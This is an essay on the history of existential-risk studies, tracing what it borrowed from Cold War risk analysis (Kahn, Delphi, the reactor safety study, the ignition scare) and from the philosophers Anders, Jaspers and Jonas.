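# What existential-risk studies took from Cold War and environmental futurism, and what it left behind

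## What existential-risk studies is, and what counts as an inheritance

Existential-risk studies is the field of research on what could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its researchers study asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, and ask whether people could ever recover from each. The field took shape after 2000, mostly in Britain and the United States.

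Others had studied global catastrophe before existential-risk studies began. During the Cold War, strategists and scientists analysed how a nuclear war might begin and what its effects would be. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, ecologists and computer modellers forecast famine and resource depletion, most famously in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Historians and critics disagree about how much the founders of existential-risk studies owe to either group.

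Two terms from the older debate recur throughout this report. A Malthusian, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, believes that population or consumption will outgrow food and other resources and cause collapse. A cornucopian, named after the horn of plenty, believes that human ingenuity keeps resources growing faster than need. Neither label fits the founders of existential-risk studies well, since most of them expected technology to bring enormous benefits but also thought it might kill everyone.

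### The basic definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope ranges from one person to a local group to all of humanity. A danger is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is a clear example.

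The word "potential" in the definition means that an existential disaster need not kill anyone. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world, uses surveillance to make its power unshakeable and permanently stops progress. He compared this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. He also concluded that never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential disaster. So although he wanted to delay particular dangerous inventions, the definition rules out giving up technology as a way to safety.

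Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, covering any risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten but left farms, governments and laboratories working would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. Researchers have never agreed where the wider category begins. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's (2024) history of the field, records that some require only serious damage to human well-being across the world, while others require the death of about a tenth of its people or comparable damage. The famines forecast in *The Population Bomb*, with hundreds of millions of deaths, would have been global catastrophes under any of these definitions, but would not by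 themselves have been existential ones.

Bostrom also made the existence of a risk depend on subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because there was some subjective probability of disaster at the time. People can assign a subjective probability even without a record of past cases. Since humanity has never gone extinct, nearly every probability of extinction in this literature rests on this kind of judgement.

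Bostrom derived a rule of thumb, maxipok, from the size of the stakes. It says that anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He thought a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risk but would do very little for world peace, so a donor following maxipok would fund the research. He didn't consider the rule absolute, since there are other moral aims. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can make extinction impossible, so the worst case is always extinction, and following maximin would mean, as he more or less put it, that everyone should party as if there were no tomorrow.

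### Founders and institutions

Beard and Torres date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, though they qualify that date, which is a convention. The philosopher John Leslie had already surveyed the threats to the species in *The End of the World* (1996), which Bostrom called excellent and cited repeatedly. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation roughly even odds of surviving the next hundred years in *Our Final Century* (2003). Bostrom grouped every way of losing the future into a single category, whereas earlier writers had mostly taken up one threat at a time, or asked about extinction and collapse.

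Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Beard and Torres date its founding to 2005, but this must be too late, because their notes list a text the institute published in 2001. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a significant share of their income to the charities they judge most effective. He later wrote *The Precipice* (2020), one of the field's best-known books.

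The field's first university home was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The donor James Martin provided the initial funding, and the university set up the institute for only three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its researchers, describes a small, cash-strapped group with three salaried researchers besides the director. At first the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for that. Catastrophic risk gradually became central to its work. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risk, at which Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković published a book on the subject. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in building an academic community.

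The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts. Sandberg gives much the same account. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, also traced the closure to the faculty's decisions, but it drew on those two documents, both from the institute's side.

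The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge still exists. Rees founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Other organisations include the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (founded in 2011), the Future of Life Institute (2014), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (2018).

### Three waves

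Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, by which they mean sets of concepts and practices.

The first wave was transhumanist, holding that technology should take humans beyond their biological limits. Bostrom combined this view with total utilitarianism, the doctrine that an act is right if it increases total well-being, so that a larger population of happy people is better than a smaller one. Together, the two doctrines make the future enormously valuable. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom guessed that the galaxies of the Virgo Supercluster could hold some 10²³ biological humans per century, or 10³⁸ if people lived as computer simulations. Compared with these numbers, the wars and plagues of history look small, and what matters is whether humanity reaches that future. Beard and Torres think the wave's reliance on these doctrines was its main handicap, because most people, including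 academics, share neither.

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that began to grow after 2009 and tries to work out how a donation or a career can do the most good. Its philosophers argued for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which one can hold without wanting to become posthuman. They ranked causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. This explains why many effective altruists put the control of artificial intelligence first, whether or not they thought it the most likely catastrophe. Few people were working on it, and more work seemed likely to help.

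They also reasoned by expected value, which multiplies the worth of each outcome by its probability. In the most striking example, Bostrom calculated that if the estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of life has even a one per cent chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people. Some readers took this as proof that existential risk should come first, while others saw it as a reason to distrust the method. In 2015 Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt redefined existential risk in these terms, as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. They were concerned about a world dictatorship that oppresses people for a long time and then falls. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because humanity's potential survives.

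The third wave, which Beard and Torres call systemic, grew as earth scientists, disaster researchers and policy scholars joined. They began to study the condition of whatever a disaster strikes, instead of sorting risks by their first cause. They borrowed the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure from disaster studies. A supervolcano is a hazard, the world's dependence on harvests that can fail is a vulnerability, and the dimmed sunlight that connects the eruption to the crops is an exposure. On this view, a modest shock can bring down an already brittle civilisation, and guarding only against spectacular hazards may create false confidence. The third wave's researchers share no ethical doctrine, and many care less about the trillions of future people who might never be born than about harm to those who would live through the collapse.

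This is one reading of the history, written by two participants. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, and Torres published an attack on longtermism in 2021. Their narrative stops in 2020. They grant that the waves are not cohesive groups, that many scholars moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before. The division is therefore better for classifying arguments than people. Bostrom, for example, founded the first wave, supplied the second wave's favourite calculation, and appears in the third with a later scheme of "civilizational vulnerabilities", which Beard and Torres think is still really about hazards.

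They trace the field to writers of speculative fiction and to "concerned scientists" who warned the public about dangers from their own disciplines. Their account of the Cold War focuses on its protesters, covering the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the conferences and journals around it. They barely mention the strategists who planned for nuclear war and quantified it, so any claim that the field also drew on those strategists needs separate evidence.

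### Four kinds of evidence for an inheritance

Almost any idea has a forerunner if one looks hard enough, so it helps to grade the evidence that one group inherited something from another. The strongest evidence is a person who was active in both groups, followed by a citation, then a borrowed method, and finally a resemblance alone.

Paul Ehrlich is an example of a personal link between traditions. He wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife Anne, and later co-wrote *The Cold and the Dark* (1984), a book on the biological consequences of nuclear war, with the astronomer Carl Sagan and others. His work connects environmental alarm to nuclear alarm, but it doesn't connect either to existential-risk studies. For that connection, Beard and Torres name Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, as a concerned scientist who became fully part of the new field, and Sandberg shows him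 at a seminar in Oxford with Bostrom and Ord in 2012. A link like this proves contact but not which ideas the person brought, since people change their minds and sometimes join a new field to get away from an old one.

A citation is weaker evidence, because a writer can cite a book for a single phrase, but it at least shows where the material came from. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a classic of nuclear strategy, for the idea that a state may gain by making its own weapons harder to control, and applies the idea to nanotechnology. This is a borrowing from Cold War analysis, though a small one. Some of Bostrom's Cold War material came second-hand. He took a grim remark about nuclear war by the mathematician John von Neumann from an essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

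Omissions from a reference list are harder to interpret. None of the paper's 104 references is to Ehrlich, *The Limits to Growth* or Herman Kahn, the strategist best known for reasoning in detail about how a nuclear war might go. Bostrom may not have read them, or may have absorbed their ideas from others, so their absence doesn't show that he rejected them. Showing that a founder rejected Malthusian forecasting requires a passage in which he argues against it.

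It is hard to tell whether a method was inherited or invented independently. Beard and Torres say that the first wave largely fell back on the methods of the concerned scientists, especially what they call the etiological approach, which means starting from a cause, tracing the chain to the catastrophe, and looking for a link to break. Scientists in the 1980s had traced such a chain from nuclear war through burning cities and soot in the stratosphere to famine. Bostrom and Ćirković also arranged their 2008 book by causes, with one part for nature, one for unintended consequences and one for hostile acts. The close likeness and Drexler's presence support the case for inheritance. But engineers and epidemiologists trace causes too, and the founders could have learned the method elsewhere. The reappearance of a more unusual method would be stronger evidence of inheritance.

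A resemblance between two ideas does not show that one came from the other. Lord Byron once mused to friends that if a comet threatened the Earth, men might use steam to tear up mountains and hurl them at it. In 2002, Bostrom proposed meeting an asteroid with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb, but nobody would call his proposal an inheritance from Byron's. Resemblance can still matter, because two forecasts may go wrong for the same reason even if the forecasters never heard of each other. The comparison between today's warnings about artificial intelligence and the famine forecasts of the 1970s therefore depends on why the earlier forecasts failed and whether the same reasons apply now, not on whether the warnings descend from those forecasts.

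## 1945–1975: Probabilities, scenarios and expert panels in Cold War analysis

Between 1945 and 1975, American physicists, strategists and engineers developed several methods for reasoning about disasters that had never happened. Most of these methods began in weapons work. Scientists who opposed the arms race warned of some of the same disasters, but without quantifying them.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

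In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The explosion could heat nitrogen nuclei until they fused, and the heat from that fusion might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to rule it out. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus.

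Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the physics in a classified report in 1946, the year after the first test. They asked whether a mass of burning air would gain energy from fusing nitrogen faster than it lost energy through X-rays, which hot electrons give off and which escape because air is transparent to them. Where they lacked data they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at the most extreme temperatures, but the bombs then under consideration could not heat enough air that far. The report's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that even with far larger bombs a second kind of energy loss would make a chain reaction in air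 impossible. The three nevertheless wanted more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge, who were not told why, measured the reactions in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed.

The famous number comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

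The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which a reader could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 compares two rates of energy flow and does not measure the odds of ignition. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In the 1970s, after another physicist repeated the figure in print, Bethe had replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Kent still thinks Compton probably said what Buck reported, since Compton never corrected her. Others have since misquoted the figure, including Horgan, who gives it in *Bethe, Teller,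 Trinity and the End of Earth* as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Compton could be read more charitably, though Kent doesn't do so. Even if the physics makes ignition impossible, the physicists might have got the physics wrong, and three in a million could express how far Compton trusted them. The figure would then be a subjective probability. But Compton and Bethe had much the same evidence and held very different degrees of belief, so whether the 1945 test was an existential risk in Bostrom's sense depends on whose belief one uses. On Bethe's later account of his own views, it hardly was.

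Kent was more interested in how large a risk anyone should accept. His main case was a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that similar collisions happen in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars are not vanishing quickly, and they used these facts to derive upper limits on the risk. Kent insisted that an upper limit is not an estimate, because the true risk may be zero. But he argued that anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. One group's main limit was two in a hundred million over ten years. Multiplied by six billion people, that is 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

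He then scaled up British safety rules for nuclear waste, which cap the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. The equivalent limit for killing everyone would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. By the same reasoning, Compton's figure of three in a million, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton may have thought that acceptable in a war that was killing millions, but nobody consulted the rest of the world.

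### Kahn's postwar states and scenarios

Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force. Many people in the 1950s took it for granted that an all-out thermonuclear war would annihilate both sides. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, disagreed, arguing that such a war would be an unprecedented catastrophe but "still be a limited catastrophe". He expanded the argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a long book based on his lectures at Princeton, which sold 30,000 copies. It contains a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

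| Americans dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row describes the death of nearly everyone in the country. Kahn wanted readers to see that the differences between the rows matter. Someone who regards every nuclear war as the end of the world has no reason to prefer ten million deaths to eighty million, and so no reason to build shelters or think about how to stop a war once it has started.

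The column of recovery times is the weak part of Kahn's table. No country had ever lost 80 million people and then rebuilt, so he had to extrapolate. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reproduces one of his comparisons, with the Soviet Union, which lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. But the Soviet Union still had most of its territory and a working government. The table also gives a recovery time for every level of destruction, as if no economy could be too damaged to restart. Kahn drew it up two decades before researchers asked whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests in countries that had not been bombed.

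He knew that his numbers looked more certain than they were, and he tried to make up for this with words like "might" and "about". In the passages that Wohlstetter collects, he argued that vague words mislead as well, and that people can communicate even an intuition accurately only by quantifying it. This is a reasonable defence of stating a guess as a number, but it gives no reason to think the guess is right.

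Every row of the table ends in recovery, so in Bostrom's terms all these wars are endurable. Kahn did consider the destruction of the whole world, but mainly through an imaginary Doomsday Machine, which would destroy it automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line. He used the machine to show that a deterrent can be as frightening as anyone could wish and still be a bad idea, because nobody could control it. The sociologist Steve Fuller argued in a 2016 essay for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that existential-risk researchers try to prevent doomsday, while Kahn planned for its aftermath. The difference is real, but Fuller overstates it, since much of *On Thermonuclear War* is about preventing war, including accidental war.

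Kahn's other method was the scenario. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to the points where someone could decide differently. One example from *On Thermonuclear War* begins with a small crisis between two powers whose missiles and bombers are easy to destroy on the ground. Each side knows that a surprise attack could destroy most of either force, so each suspects that the other is tempted to strike first, and realises that the other suspects the same. Eventually one attacks out of fear, though neither wanted a war. Kahn didn't claim that this would happen, but the sequence shows how it could be prevented. If a country protects its forces well enough to survive a first strike, it can safely wait, and its enemy, knowing this, can wait too. Kahn also invented a series of future world wars,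 the last set in 1973, to see how changing weapons would expose new weaknesses.

A scenario used in this way needs to be possible and to reveal something. It doesn't need to be likely, but readers easily forget that. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high. The extra detail made the story easier to believe, even though an invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

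### The Delphi method

When nobody has data, another option is to ask many experts and combine their answers. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed a method for this at RAND in the early 1950s and named it Delphi, after the Greek oracle. In an early trial, seven experts took the role of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after several rounds of questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

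Delphi keeps the experts apart and anonymous. In an ordinary committee, a famous or talkative member can sway the rest, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have defended aloud. The organisers of a Delphi study instead send out questionnaires and, between rounds, tell everyone how the group as a whole answered.

Helmer and his colleague Theodore Gordon ran the best-known early study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons, and asked them to forecast up to fifty years ahead. The breakthroughs panel shows how the four rounds worked. In the first, its members listed inventions and discoveries they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years. The organisers merged these into one list, and in the second round each member estimated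 how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. The organisers then calculated a median date for each item and a range containing the middle half of the panel. In the third round, they reported these results and asked those who disagreed with the majority to explain why. In the fourth, the members read the explanations and could revise their dates.

The experts' estimates converged, but not always towards the right answer. They expected a permanent Moon base by the mid-1980s and a world population of about five billion in 2000, when it was just over six billion. In a 1974 report, Harold Sackman, also at RAND, attacked the method, partly because he doubted that agreement reached this way meant much. Delphi panellists whose estimates are far from the group's have to justify them in writing, and they can avoid this by moving towards the middle. The range may therefore narrow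 because of good arguments or because people are tired of arguing. Sackman was right that readers can't tell which from the range alone. The method does at least record how far apart the experts were before they heard from one another, but a report that prints only the final median omits this.

### The reactor safety study

Engineers had more data than forecasters, because even a machine that has never had a disaster is made of parts that fail fairly often. To build a fault tree, an engineer starts from the disaster, lists the events that could cause it, then lists the causes of those events, and continues down to parts with known failure rates, such as valves, pumps and switches. Bell Laboratories devised the technique in the early 1960s to look for ways the Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident.

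Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied fault-tree analysis to nuclear power in the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. His team combined fault trees with event trees, which trace what follows an initial fault as each safety system works or fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation and that the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it has to start. Both will happen together about once in 100,000 years. Rasmussen's team added up many such sequences and concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They expected most meltdowns to kill few people. With a hundred reactors running, they estimated that an accident would kill a thousand or more people about once in a million years. The study's summary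 noted that a meteorite would kill that many people roughly as often.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables and knocked out several safety systems at once. Rasmussen's team knew that failures could be linked in this way. Where they couldn't tell how closely two failures were connected, they took the geometric mean of the two extremes. Two valves that each fail once in 100 times will both fail once in 10,000 times if they are independent, and once in 100 times if they always fail together. The team would have used one in 1,000, a compromise that wasn't based on how valves actually fail.

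In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the commission that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could say whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. But the group thought the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after American commercial reactors had run for fewer than a thousand reactor-years in all. A single accident can't refute the study's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, but it makes the rate harder to believe. The study had, however, attributed a large share of the danger to small leaks and operators' mistakes, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. The trees were better at finding weak points than at producing a total. Rasmussen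 also had records for his valves and pumps, and anyone who multiplies probabilities in the same way without such records has to rely on judgement at every branch.

### Warnings without numbers

In London in July 1955, three months after Albert Einstein's death, Bertrand Russell made public a manifesto that they had both signed. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes genetic mutations, also signed it. The signatories' main fear was radioactive fallout. In the passage that Beard and Torres quote, they admitted that no one knew how far the particles might spread, but reported that the best authorities thought a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", rather than on behalf of any nation. They added that experts thought the worst outcome was possible, but that none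 would call it certain.

The manifesto's signatories gave no probability, and they hardly needed one to argue that governments should renounce war altogether. The possibility that a war might kill everyone is a strong reason to do so, whether the chance is one in three or one in thirty. Kahn needed numbers because he was comparing how much good different shelters, missiles and war plans would do. Four years after the manifesto, he directly attacked the belief in annihilation, but his own case rested on also untested assumptions about how much fallout the survivors could live with.

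The minutes on the Doomsday Clock do not represent a probability or a length of time, although the clock looks like a measurement. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, calls it a metaphor. The magazine first put the clock on its cover in 1947, with the hands close to midnight, which stands for global destruction. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good on the page. The *Bulletin* moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons, and back to seventeen minutes in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at perhaps any other time, but the clock stood at seven minutes both before and after the crisis. The *Bulletin* next moved the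 hands in 1963, away from midnight.

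## 1956–1984: German philosophers on the duty to keep humanity in existence

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 took it for granted that the end of the human race would be a disaster. Three philosophers trained in Germany examined that assumption more closely, and asked why it moved people so little. They belonged to one circle. Günther Anders and Hans Jonas had both studied under Martin Heidegger, Anders was the first husband of the political theorist Hannah Arendt, and Karl Jaspers had supervised her doctorate. Anders asked why people who understood the danger of nuclear war carried on as before. Jaspers asked whether anything could justify running the risk. Jonas later asked why human beings ought to exist at all.

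### Anders and the limits of imagination

Anders liked to call himself an untimely thinker (Müller and Mellor, 2019, *Utopia Inverted*). The first volume of his main work, *The Obsolescence of Human Beings*, came out in 1956. Its central idea is the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, which *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* (Fuchs) calls the Promethean gap. Anders observed that people can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but cannot mourn them or feel enough remorse (quoted in Dawsey, 2026).

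According to Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, Anders attributed this to ordinary limits on imagination rather than to wickedness. Those limits did no harm until people could kill on such a scale. A very large crime may then be easier to commit than a small one, because those who plan it retreat into calculation. Kahn's table of dead Americans and years to recovery looks like an example, though Kahn would have replied that people who can't feel the difference between ten million deaths and eighty million need numbers all the more.

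The gap affects leaders as much as anyone else. In "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which Aphelis excerpts, Anders wrote that those who control the bomb "too are fundamentally incompetent", through no fault of their own. Electing wiser leaders would therefore not close the gap. His remedy was to practise fear. He told readers to "have the courage to be afraid" (quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene*, 2024), and he wanted them to frighten their neighbours too.

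In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues measured something like Anders's gap. They asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky used this result in the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that people's collective fear is probably out of proportion to the threat. The two founders agreed with Anders about the defect but drew the opposite lesson, that people should rely on calculation when their feelings fail to reflect the scale of a threat.

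Using fear as a remedy also poses a problem, because in Kahn's scenario of a crisis between two vulnerable powers, fear starts the war. Anders had an answer in theses he wrote for students after a seminar in Berlin in February 1959. In the Spanish version, *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, Anders (1960) asked for a "loving" fear, meaning fear for the generations to come and not for oneself. This differs from a general's fear of a surprise attack, but Anders had no evidence that people could learn one without the other.

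### Jaspers and the two threats

Jaspers gave a radio lecture on the atom bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a book, *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Mankind* (1958), which appeared in English in 1961. He warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end human life, and that totalitarian rule over the whole world could end any life worth living. He did not accept that survival must always come first. If the free countries gave up their bombs unconditionally, he feared, they might save humanity's existence by surrendering what made it human. He therefore left open the possibility that people might one day have to risk everything for freedom. He hoped that a change in how people think and conduct politics would spare them the choice.

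Anders attacked this position in his theses. His best argument was that a tyranny may soften or fall, but nothing could change after a nuclear war that killed everyone. He added that a government that threatens to destroy the whole world in the name of freedom is itself behaving like a totalitarian one.

In Bostrom's later terms, a tyranny would belong in the same class as extinction only if it were permanent. Jaspers's dilemma is therefore real only if the tyranny would last forever, or nearly so, and Jaspers didn't establish that it would. The Soviet Union, the regime he had most in mind, collapsed 33 years after his book appeared.

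### Jonas's new imperative

Jonas had left Germany in 1933 and was teaching in New York when he gave the lecture *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), which became the opening of his best-known book. The lecture opens with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* praising human cleverness. Man ploughs the earth and nets the fish, but the earth is "unwearied" and the sea inexhaustible. Jonas argued that because people believed they could do nature no lasting harm, their treatment of it raised no moral questions. Ethics concerned how people living at the same time treated one another. "Love thy neighbour" is typical, because the neighbour is alive and close by. Nobody blamed a well-meaning man for the distant effects his act might have, and people didn't need scientific knowledge to behave well.

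Modern technology removes each of these conditions. Its effects spread round the world, add up and often can't be undone. Each generation acts in a situation that earlier ones have already altered, so experience is a poor guide. People now need to foresee far more, yet their ability to predict a technology's effects lags behind their ability to build it. Jonas concluded from this lag that people who can't tell where a powerful technology will lead have a moral reason to hold back.

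Jonas oversimplifies the history. Plato compared the hills of Attica, after rain had carried off their soil, to the bones of a wasted body, so he knew that land could suffer lasting damage. But that damage was local, and Jonas needed only the narrower, nearly true claim that earlier moralists had never had to consider whether human action might end the species.

Jonas worded his new imperative in four ways. The first is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Two others restate this negatively, as bans on destroying the future possibility of such life and on endangering the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely. The last is to include "the future wholeness of Man" among the things one wills. Jonas modelled the rule on Kant, who asked whether a person could, without contradiction, will that everyone act on the same principle. But as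 Jonas pointed out, Kant's test can't produce this rule, because there is no contradiction in wanting a good time now and no people later. He addressed his imperative mainly to governments, since private choices seldom decide whether the species survives.

The word "genuine" matters as much as "permanence" because Jonas, as Oliveira (2025) stresses, wanted to protect the integrity of the human essence as well as physical survival. Like Bostrom, he would have counted the society in *Brave New World* as a disaster, but for nearly the opposite reason. Bostrom objected to the end of progress, while Jonas objected to people using drugs and brain stimulation to manage one another, which he thought turned responsible persons into programmed systems.

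### Fear, forecasts and wagers

In 1972 Jonas still argued that fear works against dangers close enough to hit the people deciding but fails for the distant ones that matter most. By the time he published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979, he had made fear into a method for finding things out, the "heuristics of fear." In the passages collected in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, he argued that we learn what is at stake only when we know that it is at stake. His discussion of life extension is a good example. Few people had thought of a steady supply of newcomers, who see the world for the first time, as valuable. They notice its value only when they face the prospect of a world where hardly anyone dies, and so hardly anyone can be born.

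*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books of the 1984 English edition of Jonas's book, divides his method into two tasks. People should use forecasts to picture the remote effects of a technology vividly, and train themselves to be moved by what might happen to people not yet born. This closely resembles Anders's idea of the courage to be afraid, from two decades earlier. The two men were old friends, so Jonas may well have taken the idea from him.

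Jonas next proposed a rule for decisions. When forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He gave three reasons in the book. First, a large change to a working system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, a problem evolution avoids because its steps are small. Second, technological developments gather momentum, so people can choose how they begin but may be unable to correct their course. Third, what people might lose, humanity itself, has a value that nothing can outweigh. The argument about momentum is the best of the three. The comparison with evolution is weaker, because mutations are undirected and engineers can at least test what they design. The argument about value assumes what Jonas still had to prove, that humanity's existence matters absolutely.

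Jonas anticipated that people would mock alarmists whose predicted disasters didn't happen, and he thought this unjust. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote. He was right that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. But this defends a failed forecast only if someone can show that people acted on the warning and that their action prevented the disaster. Without that condition, the argument would excuse every false alarm, including any among the famine forecasts of the time.

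In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas followed his rule about forecasts with a ban on certain wagers. He argued that every action is a gamble to some degree, and that nearly every action puts other people's interests at stake as well as one's own, as a motorist does on every journey. But nobody may stake everything that others have in order to improve their lives. A statesman may do so only to save them from the greatest evil, as when he leads a country into war because the alternative is its destruction. Jonas concluded that this rules out the great gambles of technology, because people undertake them to improve life, not to save what exists or to end what is unbearable. Above these limits he placed an absolute one, that no one may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole."

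### Why there ought to be people

Jonas couldn't base an absolute ban on the rights of future people, because people who don't exist have no rights, and if nobody is ever born, nobody can complain. Philosophy World Democracy quotes his conclusion that the duty must be independent of rights and reciprocity. His model was a parent's care for a newborn child, who can give nothing back. This example shows how a duty can be one-sided, but it doesn't show that anyone has a duty to have children.

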